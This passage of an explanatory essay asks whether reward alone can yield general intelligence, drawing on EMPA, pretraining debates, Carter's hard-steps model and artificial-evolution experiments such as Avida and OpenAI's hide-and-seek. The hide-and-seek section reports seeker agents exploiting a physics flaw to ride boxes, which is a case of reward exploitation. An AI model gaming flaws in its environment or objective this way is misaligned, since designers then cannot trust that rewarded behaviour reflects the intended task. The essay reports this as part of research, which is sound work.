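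Strong priors can also mislead. In another small game, people saw a princess, went straight to her and ended the game, while an agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, gave a game-playing program called EMPA human-like priors. EMPA starts with the ideas that the world contains objects and agents, that agents may have goals, and that objects can push, destroy or pick up one another on contact. It uses Bayes' rule to work out the rules of each game, brings unfamiliar kinds of objects into contact to see what happens, and plans by simulating possible futures.

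The study compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. It measured efficiency as the fraction of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. Someone who completes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learner, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

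In one game, the player has to push boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA won all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps. DDQN needed 250,000 steps to win the first two and had not won the other three after a million.

EMPA can learn so quickly because its priors leave it little to find out. A game with ten kinds of objects could have more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ sets of rules, but identifying one takes only about 125 bits, which a few hundred informative steps can supply. A learner that starts from raw pixels has to consider far more possibilities.

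The comparison favors EMPA in some respects. EMPA received a description of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to see. It also wrote its theories in a subset of the language used to write the games, so its priors suited these games very closely. Tsividis and colleagues used DDQN to estimate the value of human-like knowledge, rather than presenting it as a serious rival, and suggested that such knowledge could make learning up to a thousand times more efficient.

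Neither experiment shows how much of this knowledge comes from evolution. Some of it must be learned, such as the fact that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues point out that babies have a basic notion of objects by the age of two months, but become good at recognising particular objects only at 18 to 24 months. The earliest of these ideas also mattered most in the game, which suggests that a little inherited structure may make later learning much easier.

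### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, called pretraining a "crappy evolution" in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, which he does not regard as reinforcement learning. He said engineers don't know how to repeat the evolution that made this possible, so they pretrain networks to predict internet text, a practical way to give them built-in knowledge before reinforcement learning begins.

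At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent that learned to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, without prior knowledge of them. The project was far too early, because an agent that presses keys at random almost never gets a reward. Similar agents work today because they start from language models that have already learned a lot about web pages.

He also said that people make little use of reinforcement learning for intelligence tasks such as problem-solving, and use it more for motor skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, because he finds he can predict himself and others better by assuming that people do use it for intelligence tasks. Neither offered experimental evidence.

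In the interview, Patel objected that pretraining gives a model knowledge, while evolution had to pass everything through a small genome and so mainly gave animals a way to acquire knowledge. Karpathy largely agreed, but said pretraining does both. A network that learns to predict text picks up facts and also develops general methods, including the ability to learn from examples in its prompt. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep the methods, which he calls a cognitive core.

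If Karpathy is right, pretraining resembles the outer loop and learning from a prompt resembles the inner loop. But people wrote the text used in pretraining, so the success of pretraining doesn't show that a machine could reach the same starting point from reward alone.

### The gap between human and machine experience

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) argued that evolution can't explain why people need so much less data than machines. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour will encounter about 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as much.

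His main argument against the evolutionary explanation is the small size of the genome. He gives this as 3 gigabytes, which counts a whole byte for each base pair. The correct figure of 750 megabytes strengthens his argument, since a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. He concludes that evolution probably found good settings for learning and good rewards, and that people do the equivalent of training a network's parameters during their own lives.

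This is a good argument that babies don't inherit the equivalent of a pretrained model, but inherited priors could still greatly reduce how much experience they need. Even a small amount of information can do this if it rules out the right possibilities. EMPA's built-in concepts, for example, would take up only a tiny part of a genome, but they helped it learn thousands of times faster than DDQN on many games.

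Patel also argues that even if training on trillions of tokens only makes up for what people inherit from evolution, models still need far more practice than people to learn each additional skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill. However, a model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt. Models therefore seem to learn quickly from what they read in a prompt and slowly when training changes their parameters, and it isn't obvious which kind of learning we should compare with a person learning a trade.

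People who think the gap is mostly an illusion say that many of the comparisons are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 or 30 hours has already spent more than 16 years learning about objects, roads and other people. Patel replies that, even counting those years, Waymo and Tesla have used at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* says networks are also hard to compare with animals because they usually have no body and passively receive whatever data researchers give them.

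The text comparison also leaves out the senses. By one estimate, the eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12, about 15 times the information in a training set of 40 trillion tokens. Gwern objects in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that most of this input is redundant, since someone looking at a screen sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next. Blind and deaf people also have normal general intelligence, as Gwern and Patel both point out, so the quantity of sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent.

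Size may be more important, because larger networks learn more from each example. The brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, while outsiders guess that the largest models have around 10 trillion parameters. Patel used a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study to argue that size can't explain much of the gap:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that no model can avoid, and A and B are constants. In the study, α was 0.34 and β was 0.28. When computation is split optimally between size and data, the size term (A/N^α) is β/α, or 0.82, times as large as the data term (B/D^β). An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same error. It would then need about 8.5 times less data (1.82 to the power 1/0.28), which still leaves a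 thousands-fold gap.

However, the formula describes networks trained in the usual way. Gwern suspects that very large networks would generalise much more like people if they trained on small, carefully chosen datasets with unusually large adjustments at each step. He calls this speculative, and testing it would mean training models with trillions of parameters.

Mental simulation could also explain part of the gap, because an agent that has learned a model of its world can practise inside that model. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that learns this way, played 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours each. Its median score was 1.29 times the human benchmark, but it beat that benchmark on only 15 of the games. It did worst where rewards were rare, as in Private Eye, where it scored 100 against about 70,000 for people.

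Steven Byrnes, who proposed that the brain has separate steering and learning subsystems, doubts that these explanations are enough. He agrees that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair. As a fairer comparison, he suggests giving a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, followed by 30 hours in a real car. He says that no existing algorithm could then drive like a person. If one could, he says, companies would already be using it, because it would be much easier than their current methods.

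Someone who thinks the gap is mostly an illusion answered that the resulting network might be too large for a car's computer. One of Tesla's onboard computers has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. He estimated about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried this, so the disagreement is unresolved.

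Byrnes also argues that imagined practice should count towards how much experience a learner needs. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. Even if a later version needed only 100 real games and imagined the rest, he would still consider the 40 million figure important for understanding how it learns. People mostly don't take in new experience while they are imagining or remembering something, so imagination takes up part of a human lifetime too.

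### What this implies for a learner with only a reward

If Zador and Karpathy are right, a learner that starts with only a reward has to find a substitute for everything animals inherit. That inheritance could be as much as 6 × 10⁹ bits, the capacity of the genome. A pass/fail attempt provides at most one bit, so a learner that relied on such rewards alone might need 6 billion attempts. At an hour each, these would take about 680,000 years, or eight months for a million copies working in parallel. A beginner that nearly always fails would need far more attempts, but fewer would be needed if the useful content of the genome is much smaller than its capacity.

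If Patel is right that evolution mainly found a good learning algorithm and good rewards, then a machine that had both might need only as much experience as a child. But that machine would be starting with more than a reward. Someone would first have to find the algorithm, and the amount of experience in a childhood doesn't tell us how hard that would be.

If the gap is mostly due to priors, size and simulation, a learner with only a reward would need long and intensive training, but only once. After it had learned enough about the world from its observations, it could learn new skills quickly. The main requirement would then be computation, because large networks and simulated practice both use a lot of it.

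Byrnes expects learning to take much less compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with an algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. His account still includes the steering subsystem's innate responses, so the learner would need more elaborate rewards than one point per pebble.

On all four views, most of the information in an animal's behaviour comes from somewhere other than reward. Silver and colleagues can accept this, since their hypothesis allows both innate knowledge and learning from observations. But it means we can't infer from how fast animals learn that learning from reward alone would be fast enough to be practical.

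However, a machine may not need to learn as efficiently as a person. Patel points out that companies can afford very wasteful training because one trained model can serve billions of sessions. The same applies to a reward learner that can easily gather experience, as in Go, where a computer can play millions of games. It applies much less to skills that a machine can practise only in the real world, where each attempt takes time and mistakes can be dangerous.

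## Why the same objective rarely produced general intelligence

Natural selection shaped bacteria, grasses, beetles and humans by the same criterion, relative reproductive success. Yet of the millions of species alive today, only humans build radio telescopes. Since the criterion was the same, some other difference must explain why humans became generally intelligent and beetles did not. So selection for reproductive success can't be enough by itself to produce general intelligence.

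Lineages that did not evolve general intelligence have also succeeded. Klotz (2026) points out in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that cyanobacteria have existed for roughly three billion years. Horseshoe crabs have kept much the same form for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. This comparison favors the crabs because it sets a whole group of species against a single one, but it shows that organisms can persist very well with little intelligence. Even TechTalks, which regarded natural evolution as proof of the reward-is-enough hypothesis, conceded that evolution had also produced all sorts of unintelligent life and called repeating the human result through reward alone "a hard bet".

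### When a bigger brain pays

Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that different environments require different abilities. Silver and colleagues suggest that echolocation in bats, whale song and tool use in chimpanzees may come from maximising different rewards in different environments. By the same reasoning, a bacterium has no intelligence because it would gain too little from it.

Brains use a lot of energy. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, so a gram of brain uses about twelve times as much energy as a gram of the rest of the body. One hypothesis is that our ancestors could supply this energy because a richer diet allowed their guts to shrink. The benefits of a large brain can also be large. Klotz cites a finding that birds with relatively large brains die less often in the wild.

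Selection for fitness can favour a larger brain in one place and not in another. Suppose a bird raises four chicks, each with a 50% chance of surviving to breed, which gives a fitness of 2. A mutation produces a larger brain, which uses so much energy that the bird raises only 3.5 chicks on average. If the larger brain raises each chick's chance of survival to 55%, fitness falls to about 1.93 and selection removes the mutation. In a less predictable place, where the larger brain raises the chance from 50% to 60%, fitness rises to 2.1 and the mutation can spread.

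Physical surroundings can't fully explain the difference, though, because beetles, antelopes and early humans lived side by side on the African savannah. Silver and colleagues can account for this because they count an agent's body as part of its environment. A beetle has no hands and no room in its head for a large brain, so the savannah offers it different opportunities. But an animal's body is the product of its entire ancestry, so "the environment" now includes the results of hundreds of millions of years of earlier selection.

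This reply saves the hypothesis by narrowing it. Reward is enough only where the environment, including the body, favours enough of the steps towards intelligence, so the environment explains most of the difference between humans and beetles. To repeat the result, an engineer would have to know which features of our ancestors' environment mattered, and researchers have tried to find out by building artificial worlds. Klotz mentions rapid change, social competition and unpredictable resources. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed that primate brains grew mainly to manage complicated social lives, and primates that live in larger groups do tend to have a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer. This doesn't explain why humans are the only primates to have developed advanced technology.

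### One species in 50 billion

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie et al., 2021) recounts an exchange between the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Mayr argued that human-like intelligence must be very improbable because only one of about 50 billion species had evolved it. Sagan replied that many individually unlikely paths can add up to a likely outcome. If each of 50 billion species had an independent one-in-50-billion chance of evolving such intelligence, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%.

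Intelligence can therefore be extremely rare per species and still be likely per planet. The chance per planet matters to someone who could re-run the whole history of life, but someone who could train only a few thousand agents would have to rely on the far lower chance per lineage.

Mayr's figure also overstates the number of real chances for general intelligence to evolve. Related species share most of their history, and many lived before the air contained enough oxygen for large animals. An early success may also prevent later ones. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans have caused mass extinctions and firmly occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, most such species will be alone on their planets even if their kind of intelligence is fairly easy to evolve.

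### Easy planets and hard planets

Observers always find intelligence on their own planet, because planets without it have no one to notice its absence. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

Suppose a billion planets have life, and intelligence is either easy to evolve, arising on one in ten of them, or very hard, arising on one in a million. Intelligent life then exists on 100 million planets if it is easy to evolve, and on a thousand if it is hard. A traveller who landed on one of the billion planets at random and found intelligent life would have strong evidence that it was easy, because the discovery is 100,000 times as likely in that case. The planet's inhabitants seem to have no such evidence, because they would find intelligent life on their own planet in either case.

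Philosophers disagree about whether our own existence is evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, and Shulman and Bostrom examine two leading answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that class lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard. Someone who began by thinking easy and hard equally likely should therefore still think so.

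Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), people should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence is easy, there are 100,000 times as many inhabited planets, so SIA makes the easy hypothesis 100,000 times as likely as the hard one, and the inhabitants reach the same conclusion as the traveller.

The disagreement is about whether intelligence is hard to evolve everywhere. If it were easy to evolve on half of the billion planets and hard on the other half, it would arise on 50 million of the easy planets and only 500 of the hard ones. Under both rules, observers should then conclude that they are almost certainly on an easy planet. But an engineer's computer might lack the conditions that made intelligence easy to evolve there.

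Shulman and Bostrom's own hard case is far more extreme, in that intelligence evolves on only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who accepts SIA should then still believe that intelligence evolves easily, even if the other evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one. Many people would count this against SIA. SIA also implies that the universe certainly contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as one initially gave that idea a probability above zero.

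Even SIA doesn't imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If it arose very quickly and reliably, most civilisations would be on younger planets, and others might have reached Earth before humans evolved. A few advanced civilisations could also run simulations containing so many observers that further civilisations would add little to the total. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under SIA, intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, which would require far less luck than odds of one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

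### Crows, octopuses and shared luck

Under SSA, we can still learn from traits that observers did not need in order to exist. Suppose echolocation exists on either 1% of inhabited planets or all of them, and both seem equally likely. Humans could have existed without bats, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Intelligence in animals outside the human line is informative for the same reason.

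The tiny wormlike ancestor that humans share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago, and the human line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty nevertheless bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Moravec's point that such abilities evolved separately is good evidence against the idea that only extraordinary luck could turn the earliest nervous systems into fairly clever brains. (Chimpanzees add little independent evidence about humans, because the two share most of their evolutionary history.)

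Lineages can evolve a trait separately and still depend on the same lucky feature of a common ancestor. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor may likewise have made later intelligence possible, and that nervous systems may have been very hard to evolve. Crow intelligence may also work in a way that doesn't extend to human abilities, just as a chess program can beat any human without being a step towards a program that can converse.

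Shulman's slides list three interpretations of the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve from the wormlike ancestor, it may be a hard step beyond the intelligence of crows and chimpanzees, or the ancestor may have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. A hard step between chimpanzees and people would be a larger obstacle for engineers than a lucky ancestral design, because they can study many existing nervous systems but humans are the only living example of a species that has taken that step.

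### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from its timing that human evolution was very lucky. Intelligent life took over four billion years to appear on Earth, roughly half the Sun's expected lifetime of ten billion years. Evolution and the burning of stars are different processes, so there is no obvious reason for their timescales to match. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, humans would probably have appeared on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that on the rare planets where it evolves in time, it tends to appear late.

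His model contains a few "hard steps", which are essential for producing humans but would each take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. If a step has a small constant chance λ per year, its chance of happening within t years is about λt. For n equally hard steps that must happen in order, the chance is about (λt)ⁿ/n!, which is proportional to tⁿ. Among the planets that complete all n steps within a habitable lifetime T, the average finishing time is therefore nT/(n + 1).

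| Number of hard steps | Average finish if the planet is habitable for 10 billion years | Average finish if it is habitable for 5.7 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 billion years | 2.9 billion years |
| 2 | 6.7 billion | 3.8 billion |
| 3 | 7.5 billion | 4.3 billion |
| 4 | 8.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years. Carter used the longer lifetime and proposed one or two steps. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language. Later climate models suggested that Earth will stay habitable for only about another billion years, which is a better fit for roughly four steps.

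We can infer very little from the timing about how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson compared the problem to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour, when we hear only about the people who succeed. Locks that would normally take 1, 10 or 100 hours, or even a million years, all take about the same time in the successful attempts, because anyone who spent longer ran out of time.

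The model is more useful for limiting the number of steps. With seven hard steps, only about a fifth of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did, so hundreds of hard steps are very unlikely. The model also limits how many could be recent. If there were four hard steps and the last was the origin of humans, the chance that any of the other three fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is only about 0.4% (3 × 6 million / 4.5 billion). Shulman and Bostrom infer that this period probably contained at most one hard step.

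### How rare the dates make intelligent life

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a Bayesian calculation. They used approximate dates for the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence to estimate how long each transition would take on average. Before considering the dates, they treated every order of magnitude as equally likely, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁹ years. They also made a correction because we could observe only a history in which every transition happened in time.

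The table shows the probability, in their model, that an Earth-like planet has more than a 1% chance of completing all the transitions while it is habitable.

| Transitions included | Before considering the dates | After considering the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| The same, plus complex cells | 27% | 0.2% |
| The same, plus sexual reproduction | 18% | 0.03% |

The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. The dates are good evidence against very short waiting times, but they can hardly rule out very long ones because of the selection effect. The high probability given to long waits therefore comes mostly from the upper limit of 10¹⁹ years. That limit would have to be lowered to about 40 billion years for the three-transition model to give even a 10% probability that intelligence has better than a one-in-ten chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and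 colleagues consider such a limit unrealistically low, but nobody has direct evidence that these transitions usually take billions of times longer than that. They also acknowledge that adopting SIA would reverse their conclusion.

Another independent case would change the estimate much more than an earlier date would. For example, multicellular life evolved more than 40 times, so its evolution can't be astronomically improbable.

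Even if intelligent life is as rare as the calculation implies, artificial intelligence isn't necessarily hard to build. Engineers don't have to originate life, complex cells or sex. Only the difficulty of the transition to intelligence bears directly on their task, and the calculation can't show that this transition was the improbable one.

### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that human evolution may not have required any hard steps, meaning highly improbable evolutionary events. Humans need air with at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level, and Earth's atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of the planet's history. On this account, humans evolved late because Earth took that long to become suitable for them.

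They also argue that an event that seems to have happened only once need not have been improbable. The ancestors of plants and most algae gained photosynthesis by absorbing a cyanobacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as unique, until they recognised that an amoeba had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. They know of only three photosynthetic species in the amoeba's group. If these species had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably have no sign that the event had happened twice. In other cases, the first success may have prevented later ones by taking the available food and space.

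Mills and colleagues apply both ideas to humans. Tool use, problem-solving and communication exist in other animals to some degree, and human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives before all but one of those lineages died out. Whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction is still debated. Mills and colleagues present this account as a testable alternative to Carter's model and do not claim to have refuted it.

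Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet caused long delays but keeps some hard steps. He adds waiting periods after a step, during which the next step can't happen. If these periods total Δ years, the average finishing time for n steps becomes (nT + Δ)/(n + 1). With T at 5.7 billion years and Δ at 1.5 billion, the average is 4.3 billion years for two steps and 4.65 billion for three, so the best fit falls from four steps to two or three.

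One of Watson's remaining steps is the combination of traits that separates humans from their closest relatives. He sees no fundamental reason a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years. Oxygen levels may explain why there were no people a billion years ago, but they don't explain why there were none for most of the last 400 million years. Brains may have needed that time to improve gradually, or an unlikely event may have taken that long to happen. The date humans appeared is consistent with both explanations.

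Astronomers may be able to test part of this dispute by looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres on other planets. These should be rare if oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, whereas Mills and colleagues expect them to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. But finding algae on another planet would reveal little about the step from apes to people.

*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall) extends Carter's model to disasters that can undo a step. A long wait between steps gives disasters more chances to interfere, so on planets that succeed, the vulnerable steps will tend to have followed one another quickly. A short interval between two steps therefore doesn't prove that the later one was easy.

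### How much of human ability is culture

The last step to human technology may have required more than a change in the brain. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but clear evidence of symbolic thought and complex toolmaking goes back only about 77,000 years. Since then the population has grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand to over eight billion, and better brains probably account for little of that growth.

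Henrich's account of skills that build up over generations, which Patel put to Sutton, offers another explanation. Seal hunting, for example, involves making bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat so that it is safe to eat.

Suppose the method has 20 steps, with ten possible ways of doing each. Someone who had to guess the whole method at once would face 10²⁰ combinations. But if each correct step helps a little, and the group discovers and keeps one per generation, it will have the whole method in about 500 years. Learners also have to copy the steps accurately. If they have a 95% chance of copying each step correctly, only 36% of them will get all 20 right, compared with 82% if the chance is 99%.

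This may help explain why clever animals are fairly common and advanced technology is not. Accurate copying is of little use until there are complicated skills to copy, but those skills can't accumulate without it, so selection would do little to favour the first steps.

If Henrich is right, the precedent for general intelligence is a long-lived population whose members learn from one another. Silver and colleagues can accept that, because they treat imitation as one of the abilities that maximising reward could produce, and they treat other agents as part of an agent's environment.

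In their 2025 interview, Patel and Sutton disagreed about whether imitation is basic to human learning. Patel said that children try to repeat the words they hear and later copy skills such as hunting. Sutton replied that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how. A baby may want to make the same sound as its mother, he said, but it has no examples of the muscle movements required. He said that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, and that imitation is not a basic learning process in any animal. When Patel brought up school, Sutton called it an exception that should not guide our theories, since squirrels learn about the world without it.

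Sutton and Patel were partly talking about different things. A baby can get the target sound from its mother's voice and learn the movements that produce it by trial and error, so Sutton may be right about how the baby learns to make a sound and Patel about why it tries to make that one. Likewise, a novice seal hunter has to practise throwing a harpoon, but might never think of making one without elders to watch.

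Sutton said that what humans share with other animals deserves more attention than what distinguishes them. Patel objected that no other animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. Squirrels also learn by trial and error, and natural selection shaped them by the same criterion as humans, so these similarities can't explain achievements unique to humans.

Sutton could still be right that the shared part is harder to build. Animals had nervous systems for more than 500 million years before the human line separated from that of chimpanzees, and everything specific to humans evolved in the roughly 6 million years since. This suggests that most of what human intelligence requires had already evolved by the time the lines separated. But on Carter's model, even an extremely improbable step can happen quickly on the few planets where it happens at all, so the short time doesn't prove that the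 human part was easy.

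## Attempts to repeat the process in computers

Nobody can rerun the history of life to see how often it leads to something like humans. In a computer, however, researchers can choose an objective, a world and a search method, run the result as often as computing resources allow, and change one part at a time. They have done this since the early 1990s. Their systems have repeatedly developed abilities that nobody programmed into them, but none has come close to general intelligence without starting from human data.

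### Programs that copy themselves

The closest imitations of natural selection have no reward. In Tierra, a system built by the ecologist Thomas Ray, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, recount that the programs evolved ways to hinder their competitors and some became parasites. By contrast, in 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures' bodies and brains together by scoring them on tasks such as swimming, walking and jumping.

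In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used a system called Avida to study how evolution builds a complicated ability. An organism in Avida is a loop of instructions of 26 possible kinds. It runs these instructions to copy itself, and the copying introduces errors. The world holds 3,600 organisms, so every birth replaces an existing one.

Organisms need energy to run their instructions, and they get more of it by performing logic functions. An organism can read in two strings of 32 ones and zeros and output a third. If every digit of the output is correct for one of nine logic functions, the organism's energy supply goes up. The easiest functions double it. The hardest, called EQU, outputs a 1 wherever the two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ, and it multiplies the supply by 32. The rewards for different functions multiply together,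 so an organism that performs all nine gets about 34 million times as much energy as one of the same length that performs none.

Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions earned energy.

| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

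No particular simpler function was essential, but EQU never appeared when none of them was rewarded. The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tested more genomes, an average of 21.5 million different ones each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned energy. As in the example of learning to quarry for pebbles, the environment rewarded the ability but not the steps towards it.

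A longer run might have succeeded. In principle, 16 specific mutations to the ancestor could have produced EQU. If that were the only way, a blind search would have to try about 4 × 10²² combinations (26¹⁶), as many genomes as two quadrillion of these populations tested. Many other genomes can also perform EQU, so the real number is lower, but nobody knows by how much.

Even with the simpler rewards, evolution reached EQU indirectly. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps, where a step is any birth in the successful line at which the offspring differed from its parent. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 did not change it and 18 lowered it. The last step before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, the organism lost the ability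 to perform EQU.

Barton and Zuidema doubt that most real organisms could often use such a route, because a second mutation must rescue the first before selection removes it. By their formula, if the first mutation halves fitness, these pairs become established 2μ times as often as single helpful mutations, where μ is the rate of the second mutation. Avida's rate of 0.0025 per instruction gives one pair for every 200 single helpful mutations. At 10⁻⁸ per site, roughly the human rate, there would be one pair for every 50 million.

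Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that rewarding useful intermediate steps had biased the experiment towards success, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. This is a good defence of Avida as a model of evolution, but it is awkward for anyone who hopes to specify a simple objective and leave the rest to search. The designers wrote an ancestor that could already replicate and supplied the one logic instruction from which organisms could build all nine rewarded functions. They matched each reward to the difficulty of its function and offered none for functions beyond the nine.

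### Opponents in place of a ladder of rewards

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which competition replaced a graded list of rewards. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned +1 if they were all hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The only other reward signal was a penalty for leaving the play area, so the agents were never directly rewarded for touching a box. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

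At first the agents only ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to push a ramp against a shelter and climb over the wall, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the seekers could move. After 380 million games, the seekers discovered they could climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box as well.

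OpenAI wrote that its researchers had not known the environment allowed some of these strategies. The seekers that rode boxes in effect exploited a flaw in the simulated physics, which let an agent drag a box along while standing on it. These strategies are good evidence that a simple reward can produce abilities its designers did not specify. The experiment also shows how competition can supply intermediate steps, because each team's success gave the other a problem only slightly harder than the last.

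But the designers had made these inventions easy to discover. An agent could grip or lock an object with a single action, and it received the positions of objects as numbers instead of having to work them out from an image. The agents also needed 132 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, in the standard set-up before the hiders learned to lock the ramps. When the researchers used batches of experience an eighth as large, the agents did not get that far.

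Progress stopped when the hiders locked everything, because the seekers had no way to counter this in that world. The researchers also retrained the hiders and seekers on other tasks, such as remembering how many objects had gone by, to test whether they had learned anything more general. Their earlier training helped on only some of these tasks, so an agent that could build a shelter did not necessarily have a concept of objects that it could use elsewhere.

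### Worlds with millions of tasks

If an agent runs out of things to learn in one game, an obvious remedy is to give it many games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how DeepMind did this in XLand. XLand generates three-dimensional landscapes, fills them with simple coloured objects and sets goals such as "be near the purple cube" or "see your opponent". An agent receives a description of its goal and a reward for every step in which the goal is met.

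Each agent in the last generation trained for about 200 billion steps, in 700,000 different games spread over 4,000 landscapes. If a step lasted a tenth of a second, this would be more than 600 years of play. After training, the agents earned at least some reward on nearly all of the new tasks that people could do. They also did reasonably well at hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which the researchers had kept out of training. An agent facing an unfamiliar problem often moved objects around until something worked, then left them alone.

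The reward was simple, but a complex system chose the tasks. For each agent, it filtered out tasks that were too easy or too hard, and it adjusted the filter as training went on. Later generations of agents also began by imitating earlier ones. In effect, DeepMind automated the sequence of progressively harder tasks that Lenski's group had written by hand.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a successor called AdA, which had to discover hidden rules. For example, touching one object with another might turn both into a third, which the agent needed for its goal. AdA had several attempts at each task with its parameters fixed, so it could improve only by remembering what had happened earlier. On new tasks of this kind, it improved about as quickly as people did, within a few minutes.

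AdA is the clearest case of an outer loop of reward producing a fast inner loop of learning. The researchers found that its adaptability depended on a large network with a good memory, an enormous variety of tasks and a curriculum that kept the tasks at the right difficulty. But every task involved simple objects in a room. None required AdA to talk, read or plan days ahead, and it did not learn to do these things. In 2025 DeepMind built SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in many video games, starting from Gemini, a model pretrained on human data.

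### Bodies that evolve while individuals learn

These agents all had fixed bodies. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021), Gupta, Savarese and colleagues used selection to evolve bodies and reward to train behaviour. Their simulated animals had a round head and up to about ten limbs, which allowed around 10¹⁸ different bodies. Each run began with 576 random bodies and tried about 4,000 in all. Every animal learned to move from scratch by reinforcement learning, over five million steps. The researchers then held small tournaments in which the animal that had learned best produced a mutated offspring.

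The offspring inherited a body but nothing their parent had learned. Still, over the generations, selection favoured bodies that made learning easier, so behaviour that early ancestors had learned late in life appeared earlier in their descendants' lives. This is a version of the Baldwin effect in which the inherited advantage is in the limbs instead of in reflexes.

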